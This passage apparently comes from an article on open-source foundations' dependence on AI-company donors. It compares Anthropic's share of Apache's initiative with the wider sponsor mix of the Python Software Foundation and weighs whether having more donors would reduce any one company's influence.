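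### Whether more donors would help

A commenter in pauloxnet's thread argued that nobody would need to worry about one outsized donor if companies routinely gave to open source. Another thought that two or three large donors from the same industry would be only slightly better than one, and that the ideal was many donors of different sizes, with no small group providing most of the money.

Anthropic gave 86% of the known cash in Apache's initiative, which Apache has invited other AI companies to join. If the other four corporate groups in the Linux Foundation pool each gave $1.5 million, Anthropic's share would fall to 19%.

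These companies compete, so each would have a reason to object if Apache steered projects towards a rival's models. They could also donate access to their own models, which would make comparisons easier. Having several AI donors would therefore be much better than having one when projects choose their tools. But all of them would benefit if maintainers used more AI, so five might have much the same influence on that question as one.

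The Python Software Foundation (PSF) has a wider mix of large supporters. It lists seven sponsors at its highest level: Anthropic, Google, Meta, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the financial data company Bloomberg, the trading firm Hudson River Trading, and the internet delivery company Fastly. The list doesn't show how much the PSF depends on each one. In the June minutes, the PSF's director of engineering values Fastly's donated services at about $4.5 million a year, six times the yearly value of Anthropic's gift.

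Apache's ordinary work also has 62 sponsors, but the foundation could come to depend on one company's donated AI access without that dependence appearing in its cash accounts.
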